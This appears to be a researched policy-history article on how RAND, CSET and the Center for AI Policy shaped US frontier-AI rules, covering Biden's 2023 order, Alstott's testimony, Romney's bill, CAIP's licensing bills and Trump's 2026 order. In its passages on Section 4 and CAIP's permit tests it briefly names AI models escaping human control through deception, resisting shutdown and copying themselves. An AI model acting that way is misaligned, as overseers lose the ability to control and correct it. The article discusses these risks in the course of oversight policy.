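President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, is the best-documented test of whether groups that received Open Philanthropy money influenced federal AI policy. RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with the order. One of them had presented proposals to the Senate six weeks earlier, so readers can compare them with the order.

An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The 2023 order gave tasks to over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The dispute over RAND's role mainly concerns Section 4, which covers safety and security.

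### What companies had to report

Section 4's reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three examples. A model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, could find and exploit software flaws in many targets, or could escape human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" in notes that CNAS (2023) published three days after the signing, though he saw early signs of such abilities in the best existing models.

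Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidelines for these tests. Until it did, companies had to disclose any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software attacks, influencing real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy itself, but the order did not require them to run any.

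Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Department could replace. The thresholds were measured in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

| What had to be reported | Temporary threshold |
| --- | --- |
| AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
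| AI model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

To compare a training run with the threshold, we multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the running time. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a little under a third of the threshold. The company would have to run the same chips for about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

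The rules were therefore aimed at future models. That September, Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, told the Senate that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than any existing AI system had used.

Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law best known for letting presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The law let him act without Congress. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, criticized this use of the law.

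Biden relied on emergency economic powers for the cloud computing rules. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and would require foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. Section 4 also covered companies that sell synthetic DNA. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening these companies' orders and customers, and federal agencies would then require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that followed it.

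### Proposals, drafts and technical help

RAND could have influenced the order by proposing rules, writing text for officials to use, or answering their technical questions. The evidence differs for each.

Alstott (2023) publicly recommended six measures to a Senate subcommittee on September 19 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, adding that the opinions were his own and not RAND's. He also told the senators that existing AI models could assist biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND's own experiment with models of that period gave this warning little support, although a model can assist an attacker without being more useful than the internet.

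In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that policymakers had asked RAND for help with the order, and that its researchers had responded with technical advice and analysis (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*).

The claim that RAND supplied draft text comes from Politico's December 2023 reporting, which Senator Ted Cruz summarized in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. Cruz added that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a second-hand account of Politico's story, went further and claimed without evidence that RAND helped draft the "final documents."

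RAND's statements are compatible with Politico's report, since officials who ask for technical expertise may well receive it as draft paragraphs. But the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording remained in the final order. Federal agencies and White House lawyers normally revise an order many times before a president signs it.

Jason Matheny's part is also unclear. Cruz wrote that a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. Both statements can be true, because Matheny, as RAND's president, could have been describing work that others there did.

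Brendan Bordelon, who broke the story for Politico, did not think it was necessarily unusual for former White House officials such as Matheny and Alstott to keep working closely with the government from a think tank. He told Schreckinger that their links to effective altruism were the bigger issue. Open Philanthropy lists October 2023 as the date of its $10.5 million gift to RAND. The order was issued that month, so the gift came too late to pay for most of the drafting. Open Philanthropy's April gift came early enough, but no public record shows what money paid for RAND's help.

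### Did the order contain all six recommendations?

Cruz claimed in September 2024 that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The table compares them with Section 4.

| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 contained | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Reporting for clusters about ten times as powerful; no security standard; checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partial |
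| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must take steps to prevent theft and leaks | The same threshold, but developers only had to report what protections they used | Partial |
| Independent experts assess these models before and during training and before release; unsafe models can be held back | Companies report their own test results; Homeland Security recommends whether to require evaluations | Weak |
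| A safe harbor in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | None | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers | A framework that includes customer screening, with conditions on federal research money | Partial |
| Sellers must screen genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Screening standards in the same framework; no length given | Partial |

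Cruz was right that the order dealt with most of Alstott's subjects, but wrong that it contained all six recommendations. On every subject that both covered, Biden chose a weaker measure than Alstott had recommended. The difference was greatest on independent assessment. Alstott compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, in which the government can stop a launch. Under Biden's order, a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

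Independent assessment with the power to stop a release was also the closest of the six to licensing, which Matheny and Alstott had promoted earlier that year. If RAND had controlled the content of Section 4, the section would probably have included some form of licensing.

Legal limits may explain part of the difference. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create a licensing system or protect companies from lawsuits when they disclose a problem. A president has much less power to do either by executive order. RAND's private drafts may have been more modest than Alstott's testimony for the same reason. If so, comparing the order with the testimony would understate how closely the order followed RAND's advice.

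The timing also makes the similarities hard to interpret. Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order. If he was already sending drafts to the White House, he probably knew what officials were considering, and his testimony may have reflected their ideas as well as his own.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the most exact match. It may have come from RAND, but it is also a round number just above what was used to train the largest models of the time, so others could have chosen it independently. The cluster threshold shows that officials did not simply copy the testimony. The 10,000 H100 chips in the example above have a combined capacity of 10¹⁹ operations per second. Alstott's rule would have covered a slightly larger cluster, whereas the order set its threshold at 10²⁰. The order's separate threshold for biological models does not appear in his testimony.

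Some of Cruz's other claims were weaker. He wrote that Section 4 let officials monitor every company that was developing an AI model or even considering it, but the thresholds excluded nearly all of them. He also called Section 4 a plan to control speech. The closest provisions covered labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and none restricted the opinions that models could express. He also listed Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic nine months after Matheny had left.

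Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in the order and to name everyone there who had worked on it or advised the government about it before publication. He gave RAND until September 27, 2024, to respond. Full answers, together with the drafts, would show whether RAND wrote parts of Section 4 or mainly advised the people who did.

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote a letter raising a related concern about how research from groups like RAND might affect NIST's work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). NIST's work mattered because its guidelines would determine which test results companies had to report.

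### Other possible sources of the rules

In July 2023, two months before Alstott testified, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about dangers. Eight more companies joined in September. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order built on work that led to the 15 companies' commitments.

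Three of Alstott's six subjects (testing, the security of model weights and information sharing) were already part of a public agreement with the companies. Requiring reports on tests and security was a natural next step that officials could have thought of without RAND, because the reports would help the government check whether companies kept their promises.

The rules for cloud companies extended an even older measure, an executive order about foreign hackers who used American cloud services. Donald Trump issued it on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

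Some White House officials also held similar views already. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, told the Washington Examiner that he had worked for his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and make the technology "safe, secure, and trustworthy." He probably did not need RAND to persuade him that AI posed security risks. RAND therefore looks less important, but Open Philanthropy does not, because it had paid for almost all of CSET.

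RAND was not the only think tank offering the government advice on AI and security. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists Gregory Allen, the director of an AI center at CSIS, and CSET's Dewey Murdick as witnesses at the same hearing as Alstott. Their appearance doesn't show that they advised the White House.

RAND probably had more effect on the details of Section 4 than on the decision to regulate frontier models. Officials needed technical advice to define a large model or cluster, and RAND says they asked for it. Biden would probably have signed some kind of AI safety order without RAND, given the company commitments and the officials' own views. That order might have used different thresholds or contained less about synthetic DNA.

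### Trump's revocation and the return of similar ideas

Agencies finished several of Section 4's tasks in 2024, including a report on models whose weights anyone can download. Alstott had warned the Senate that once a developer publishes an entire model online, nobody can stop it from spreading. But the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, found too little evidence to justify restricting such models. Biden also signed the national security memorandum that the order had called for, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

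In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider legislation. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

Sixteen months later, his administration was considering some of the same ideas. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on May 5, 2026, to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release if companies volunteer them. The department later deleted the details from its website, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that Trump's team was "on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies."

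A draft order would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing in May. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied him not to sign. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quoted a source who called the draft "just something doomers wanted" and reported that Sacks had raised the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would become licensing in practice.

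Trump signed a revised version on June 2, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How a model qualifies | Computing power used in training, until Commerce sets other conditions | Cyber abilities, measured by a classified process |
| What companies do | Must report training, security and test results | May give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
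| Main dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Licensing | No license required | Does not authorize mandatory licensing |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the tasks in Trump's order resembled those in Biden's. Trump's order came closer to what Alstott had wanted in one respect, because it offered the government a way to examine a model before release, while Biden's reporting rules relied on the companies' own tests. But a company could refuse, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this might leave important models out. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

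RAND told Fox News in 2025 that much of its research addressed Trump's AI plans, including evaluations and cybersecurity. There is no public evidence that it helped write the 2026 order. The administration had its own reason to act, since AI models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The administration has also gone beyond voluntary testing. By July 2026 it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reported that the Commerce Department was claiming broad authority over access to AI models, although Trump's order gave the department only an advisory role in developing the classified tests. Section 4 of Biden's order, which Cruz had attacked as government control of AI, gave no agency the power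 to make a company withdraw a model.

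## The Center for AI Policy and its campaign for binding safety law

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) campaigned for binding AI safety law without Open Philanthropy's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once, and several other donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call. In May 2025, when CAIP was about to run out of money, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, named eight funders that had turned it down that year, including Open Philanthropy.

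Press accounts still grouped CAIP with Open Philanthropy's grantees. In February 2024 Politico ran Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, which covered both CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit with a similar name. Both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Bordelon wrote that "the groups" drew money from organizations with close ties to the AI industry, such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a program backed by Jaan Tallinn. He did not specify in that sentence which donor supported which group, so a reader could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy funded both.

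The groups had a lot in common. Both warned that AI might cause human extinction, and Green-Lowe had considered himself an effective altruist for 15 years. CAIP had no money from Moskovitz, but its donor Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

According to Bordelon, critics saw the two groups' lobbying as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The charge about regulation does not fit CAIP, which wanted to require companies to get permits, pay for the harm they caused and stop work in an emergency. It is harder to dismiss the concern about competition, because the effect on competitors would depend on which companies the rules covered and how officials applied them.

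### The 2024 bill

In April 2024 CAIP published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete draft bill that had no sponsor but that any member of Congress could introduce in whole or in part. According to CAIP's *Release* (2024), the bill would have created a new federal agency for frontier AI. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB*, written for his AI newsletter.

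The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of systems in the lowest level, which took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, had no new duties. Above that threshold, a developer had to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it. The model then counted as "high-concern," as did any model at or very near the frontier. Developers of high-concern models needed permits. The new agency would have had a year to define a fourth level for even more dangerous systems.

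CAIP's threshold of 10²⁴ operations was one hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, which needed about 290 days to reach Biden's threshold, would reach CAIP's in about three. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's main ideas but thought its threshold was too low.

A high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, its training, possession of its weights and its deployment, and a substantial change would require a new application. Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill called judges, would score each application within 60 days with help from private experts. For deployment permits, they would consider whether the system was reliably under control, whether the company could shut it down, and whether the system could copy itself or help make weapons. Makers of narrow tools such as weather forecasting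 systems could use a form of less than two pages.

Mowshowitz worried most about how much freedom this gave officials. The bill listed factors for them to consider, including the applicant's reputation, but did not set the score an applicant needed. A company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing whether officials would allow its release. Officials could also use reputation to favor established companies over newcomers, which gives some support to the critics' charge about competition.

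He also thought the bill would make it impossible to publish the weights of a high-concern model, although the text required officials to weigh the benefits of open source. By his count, a model with published weights would fail five of the eight deployment tests. For example, once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor it or shut it down.

Under the bill's broad liability rules, developers would often have had to pay for harm even if they had been careful, a standard known as strict liability, though the bill made exceptions for honest errors. Liability was also "joint and several." If a model, a small company's add-on and a reckless user together caused $2 billion of damage, and neither the small company nor the user could pay, the victims could collect the whole sum from the model's developer. This would have stopped a large company from escaping responsibility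 by handing risky work to a partner with no assets.

Some violations carried 10 to 25 years in prison, including training a model after officials had refused a permit. Working on a frontier model without ever applying was only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz disliked this because a developer who expected a refusal would face a lighter penalty by not applying.

In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier AI work altogether. Mowshowitz read this as letting the president declare an emergency for up to a year, which only Congress could extend. Green-Lowe told a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Both accounts can be right if the agency could act first and the president had to confirm its decision.

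Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." Prior restraint means requiring the government's permission before someone may speak or publish. Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, objected to a clause directing courts to rewrite any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it down. He read it as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was reasonable because it let judges go only as far as the Constitution permitted.

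### Senator Romney's narrower bill

Also in April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a two-page framework for regulating frontier AI. That December they turned it into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor.

The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with authority to spend $50 million. The bill covered only the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For these risks, the office would design a test of how much more harm someone could do with a model than without it. Developers would have to run the test and submit the results before release.

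The office could then review the results within 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger. A developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Like CAIP, the senators wanted the government to be able to stop a model's release. The main difference was that CAIP's bill required companies to get officials' approval before releasing a high-concern model, whereas Romney's let them release it unless officials prohibited it.

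Green-Lowe objected that Romney's bill did nothing about AI that escaped human control or upset the balance of power between countries. The text mostly supports his objection. It barred the office from requiring tests for risks outside those the bill covered, although the office had to study new dangers every two years. But Green-Lowe overstated his case when he claimed that not even Congress had matched CAIP's model bill. Romney's bill was narrower, but it was also complete legislation and had five sponsors from both parties, while CAIP's had none.

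There is no public evidence that CAIP influenced Romney's bill. Parts of the bill are more clearly linked to people at institutes that Open Philanthropy funded. The bill's findings cite the September 2023 Senate hearing where RAND's Jeff Alstott and CSET's Dewey Murdick testified. Its thresholds for models and data centers were the same as Biden's, and Alstott had recommended the one for models at that hearing. The senators introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

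### What CAIP changed in 2025

In April 2025 CAIP published a new version, the Responsible AI Act. Republicans now controlled Congress and the White House, and Green-Lowe called the new version "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy.

The bill now exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, according to Center for AI Policy (2025). RAND had cited estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each cost far less than that, so neither model alone would have brought its developer under the bill. The exemption addressed much of the worry about small companies, although a startup that spent enough to compete with the leading developers would still have been covered.

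Each remaining developer would need an independent auditor to certify that its system had enough safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would check the audit and could demand more safeguards or refuse a deployment permit. Green-Lowe argued that outside testers had little bargaining power while testing was voluntary. Companies could limit their access, rush them or show them only an early version of a model. If a failed audit could block a release, companies would have to take the auditor's complaints seriously. An auditor that wanted repeat business might still be lenient, so the system would depend heavily on whether the new office could hire people able to spot a poor audit.

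| | CAIP, April 2024 | Romney and colleagues, December 2024 | CAIP, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Registration and testing from 10²⁴ operations; permits for high-concern models | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of general-purpose AI that spend at least $1 billion on training |
| Before release | Permit from three officials | Government-designed test; the office may review the results | Independent audit, then a federal permit |
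| Can officials block a release? | Yes | Yes, for weapons and cyber risks | Yes |
| Liability | Strict, with exceptions; joint and several | No new rules | Joint and several; private suits only for damage of $1 billion or more |
| Chips and data centers | Hardware permits and tracking | Owners report very large data centers; sellers check foreign customers | Security rules for the largest data centers; reports on large chip sales |
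| Emergency powers | Yes | No | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

The $1 billion minimum for private lawsuits made the liability rules much narrower than before. Groups of people could sue only after a disaster, though the federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk. Green-Lowe saw liability as a supplement to permits. A company always has information about its own model that officials lack, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to act on that information.

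CAIP's bill would have required any wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter to report it. Romney's bill required chip sellers and cloud companies to check their foreign customers, report how they did so and flag any who might threaten national security, but it did not require them to report large sales within the United States. CAIP wanted officials to know who was accumulating chips so that they could stop AI development quickly if they ever decided to. Green-Lowe said CAIP was not asking for a pause, but he thought the government would need months to find the data centers and hire experts if it started from nothing.

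The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) called the bill ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival." CAIP offered to let members of Congress split the bill up and leave CAIP's name off. It also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

### Two lobbyists for the whole of Congress

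Green-Lowe focused on Congress because a president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump had done with Biden's, whereas Congress rarely repeals its laws. But bad laws are also hard to remove, so a funder who shared Luke Muehlhauser's doubts about which rules would help might have hesitated to pay for a campaign like CAIP's.

CAIP did not expect to win quickly. It planned to familiarize congressional staff with its proposals so that they would have a bill ready if an AI disaster or a mass movement suddenly made them want one. Green-Lowe believed that the AI safety movement had missed such a chance in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI and the movement had neither a bill nor lobbyists.

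He also thought CAIP was asking for as much as staffers would listen to. When its lobbyists suggested banning or pausing research on superintelligence, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back. CAIP also supported more modest bills, but it mostly left those to groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had a broader agenda.

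The figures for CAIP's work come from Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, except for the lobbying costs, which Legis1, a site that covers Congress, took from CAIP's official disclosures.

| Measure, up to spring 2025 | Figure | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported lobbying costs since late 2023 | $483,720 | Legis1 |
| Meetings with congressional offices | 406 | Green-Lowe |
| Suggested edits that offices accepted | Edits to three draft bills | Green-Lowe |
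| Bills endorsed | About 12 | Green-Lowe |
| Events held | 20 | Green-Lowe |
| Full-time staff | Ten at most, about six on average | Green-Lowe |
| Minimum yearly budget | $1.6 million | Green-Lowe |

Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in both chambers. At that rate, 406 meetings over the roughly six quarters since CAIP had registered its first lobbyist would cover about 68 people, in a Congress with 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. CAIP may well have known the specialists, but two lobbyists could not have kept in regular touch with most offices. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe, about 50 times what CAIP had reported in total up to that point.

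The three accepted edits would be the best evidence of influence, but outsiders cannot check them. None of the three bills passed, but Green-Lowe said the edits would have strengthened a safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials and given new powers to an agency able to use them. He did not name the offices, because doing so would have broken Washington's confidentiality norms.

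Three congressional offices quoted CAIP in press releases about their bills, and the House Science Committee linked to its endorsements of several others. Green-Lowe said CAIP was the only group listed in support of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. This shows that CAIP did work that others had neglected, but a bill with only one listed supporter was unlikely to advance.

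CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity could not have done. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe noticed that the letter used some of the language from CAIP's candidate questionnaire. In February 2025 CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's dangers to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the demonstrations.

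### Why CAIP closed

By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe wrote that its income had fallen by more than half that year and that without new donations it would have to lay off all its staff at the end of the month. The appeal did not raise enough, and CAIP shut down later in 2025.

Green-Lowe blamed a quiet collapse in CAIP's reputation among AI safety donors. He said none of the eight funders gave him a specific criticism. They told him they had found better opportunities, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that others had told them CAIP was not worth funding. He thought they were wrong and argued that donors in general gave too much to research and too little to advocacy.

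A former colleague put more of the blame on CAIP itself. He thought its worst mistake was probably hiring too fast, which left people in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical skills. Staff also disagreed about what CAIP should do, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. He had first suspected that funders were simply against advocacy, but people who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought. He still believed that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, partly for fear that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue.

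Green-Lowe's appeal supports part of this account. He wrote that in 2024 he was hiring suitable people as quickly as he could find them, and that an hour of fundraising could cover a new employee's salary for a year. He had joined CAIP to write legislation and had never formally led an organization before he took it over. Much of the original volunteer team left soon after the first professionals arrived. A donor could reasonably have seen these as warning signs even while agreeing with everything in CAIP's bill.

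The funders' reasons are known only second-hand. A rule against lobbying probably does not explain Open Philanthropy's refusal, since its Action Fund had supported Americans for Responsible Innovation the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, CAIP's most reliable supporter, had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other motives. One, who worked in government relations, thought that articles like Politico's might have frightened donors by linking them to the lobbying groups they funded. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoided groups that wanted to slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had happened to CAIP. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he had invested in Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

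## How research, staff placement and lobbying were divided

CAIP asked members of Congress to support particular laws, which few other organizations in this circle did. CSET, RAND and IAPS studied the problems, and Horizon found people to work on them inside government. If a senator wanted to license frontier models, a think tank could explain how licensing might work and a Horizon fellow could help the senator's office understand the explanation, but someone would still have to write the bill and ask other senators to vote for it.

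| Function | Legal form | Audience | Output | Typical funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research (CSET, RAND, IAPS) | 501(c)(3) charity, or a project inside one | Agencies, the White House, congressional staff, journalists | Reports, briefings, testimony | Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures; RAND also has government clients |
| Staff placement (Horizon) | 501(c)(3) charity | Congressional offices, agencies and think tanks that need staff | Trained fellows whose salaries Horizon pays | Good Ventures and donor-advised funds |
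| Lobbying (ARI) | 501(c)(4) | Members of Congress and their staff | Meetings, policy proposals, in-house research | Open Philanthropy Action Fund, among others |
| Lobbying (CAIP) | 501(c)(4) | Members of Congress and their staff | Draft bills, endorsements, suggested edits | Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors |

In practice the work overlapped. ARI has its own policy research team and deals with AI's present harms as well as catastrophic risk. CAIP published 14 research papers in less than two years, according to its executive director, Green-Lowe. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, was circulating a plan for legislation before CAIP existed.

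### Law, choice and accident

Lobbying needed separate money because Good Ventures would pay a penalty tax on any grant it earmarked for lobbying. Many donor-advised funds and company matching programs can't give to a 501(c)(4). Congressional ethics rules also limited what Horizon's fellows could do.

CSET does not lobby at all, but the law allowed charities to do some lobbying. Two charities with budgets of $2 million each could legally have spent a combined $500,000 a year on it, more than CAIP's reported lobbying costs, which averaged about $320,000 a year. Think tanks had their own reasons to hold back from lobbying. Alexa Whaley, a spokesperson for CNAS, told Politico that it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues," which helps it keep the trust of officials in both parties. Its researchers can take their own positions, and Paul Scharre supported licensing.

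Open Philanthropy could pay for lobbying through its Action Fund, as it did for ARI in 2024. It put most of its money into research and training because Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grantmaking, was unsure which laws would help. In 2023 he wrote that he now tentatively thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome. By then Open Philanthropy had committed more than $100 million to CSET.

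The rest of the division was largely due to timing. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, CSET was almost four years old and the first 15 technology policy fellows were in their posts, but neither ARI nor CAIP existed. Congress became interested in AI within months. CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Open Philanthropy neither planned nor funded it.

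### The licensing proposal

Licensing of frontier models shows how far an idea could travel through these organizations, and where the public record of its journey runs out.

On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. RAND confirmed the email's contents. Alstott said he had already shared the unpublished draft with about 40 congressional staffers, but nobody has published their names or said what they did with it.

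Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that same month. The gift probably did not pay for most of the draft, because it was already detailed and in circulation by April 19. Still, Alstott worked for an institute that Open Philanthropy funded, and he had shared a plan for legislation with people who could act on it. That is closer to lobbying than publishing a study is, although it is unclear whether he asked anyone to support the plan or was acting for RAND when he shared it.

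Jason Matheny made the same case in testimony to the House Science Committee, and Scharre and OpenAI's Sam Altman also publicly supported licensing. Lawmakers therefore heard the idea from the head of the best-known AI company as well as from think tanks.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that would require companies to get a license to work on advanced AI. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that the two senators had never followed it with a bill.

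The framework came out five months after Alstott's email, but no public document shows that either senator's staff were among the 40 recipients, and no one has matched the framework's wording to Alstott's. Blumenthal's aides were more likely than most to have received the draft, because he sat on the Judiciary Committee and was working on AI.

The Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office is also only a possible link, since the senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing. Even if the fellow did, Open Philanthropy might not have been the source of the idea, because the fellow had come from OpenAI, whose chief executive also wanted licensing. Politico did not list Hawley among the senators with a Horizon fellow.

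Anthropic's Jack Clark came out against licensing two months after Alstott's email, which would have been odd if Open Philanthropy had been running a coordinated campaign that included Anthropic. Critics outside the network, such as Deborah Raji, also opposed licensing.

Neither President Biden's executive order nor Senator Mitt Romney's bill required licenses. CAIP's bill called for permits, but no member of Congress introduced it. Alstott's draft might have given Blumenthal and Hawley a starting point for their own bill, but he had asked people to keep it private.

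### The industry's campaign in 2024

By the spring of 2024, Politico reported, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI rules. It also included Nvidia, several AI startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Some had a direct interest in the outcome. Meta, for example, gave away the weights of its models, a practice that a strict licensing system might have stopped.

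Several important lawmakers had become more skeptical of regulation:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had said in 2023 that the most advanced models "freaked" him out, and had called for regulation. As co-chair of the House AI task force in 2024, he said he would first need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.
- Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the task force with him, called licensing "the wrong path." IBM and its allies had been talking to him for months.
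- Senator Todd Young thought that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they became with the steps the government had already taken.

The lobbyists may not have changed these lawmakers' minds. Obernolte may have disliked licensing all along, and by then people had been using ChatGPT for more than a year without a catastrophe. Young had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, so his comment suggests that placing a fellow in an office does not win its support for regulation, but this is weak evidence because the fellow mostly worked on biotechnology.

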